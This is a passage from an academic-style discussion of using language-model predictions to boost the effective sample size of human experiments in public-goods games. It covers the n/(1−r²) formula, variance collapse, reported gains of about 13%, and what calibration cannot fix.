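With the best weight and unlimited predictions, n people are worth

n / (1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual choices. The margins of error in the table assume that contributions have a standard deviation of 6 tokens.

| Correlation r | 200 people are worth | 95% margin of error (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.83 |
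| 0.3 | 220 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 0.50 |

Having 10,000 predictions is nearly as good as having unlimited ones. If the predictions correlate with people's choices at r = 0.5, 10,000 of them make a sample of 200 people as informative as one of 265, and unlimited predictions would raise that only to 267. A higher correlation would help far more, but people's own inconsistency limits how high it can go.

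If the model predicts the same contribution for everyone in a condition, the correction has no benefit there, because the two averages of its predictions cancel and leave only the human average. Variance collapse is therefore a problem here too, and adding random noise with a higher temperature does not help. The model needs information that distinguishes generous people from selfish ones, and basic demographics may not provide it, as they did not in Henrich and colleagues' small-scale societies.

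The measured gains are small. Broska and colleagues (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. By Hullman and colleagues' account, this made the human sample worth at most 11,275 decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) used 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%. By the formula for averages, both results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Neither study used strategic games, and newer models or better prompts may predict individuals more accurately. However, fitting a prompt to bring the distribution of choices closer to people's does not necessarily raise this correlation, because the prompt may produce the right mix of strategies but assign them to the wrong people.

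A 13% gain would make data from 200 students as informative as data from 226, and recruiting 26 more students is usually easier than setting up a simulation. Simulation is more worthwhile when each participant is expensive, as in Andersen and colleagues' high-stakes games in India, because the money saved by recruiting even slightly fewer people would pay for a great many predictions.

### What calibration leaves unsolved

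Calibration corrects an estimated average or effect, but it does not make the individual simulated participants more realistic. Subtracting 2 tokens from each participant's contribution would put someone who gave nothing at −2 and leave the spread of choices unchanged.

Calibration does not correct the decision rule either. Populations H and M had the same cooperation rate before the permanent cooperators arrived, so a researcher calibrating at that point would have found no error, and the forecast would have stayed wrong. To correct the forecast, the researcher would have to try the intervention on some people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried adding random players to the simulation as a remedy. This changes how the simulated group behaves, but not how each of the other players responds to a given situation.

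The correction also applies only to the game that the 200 students played and the population they came from. If they were volunteers instead of a random sample, they may contribute differently from other students. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) developed a version for such samples, which works if the researcher has correctly modelled either who takes part or how people choose. This version still requires participants whose choices carry information about the target population. American students' choices can't correct simulations of Machiguenga farmers, and researchers can't collect a human sample from people who lived a century ago.
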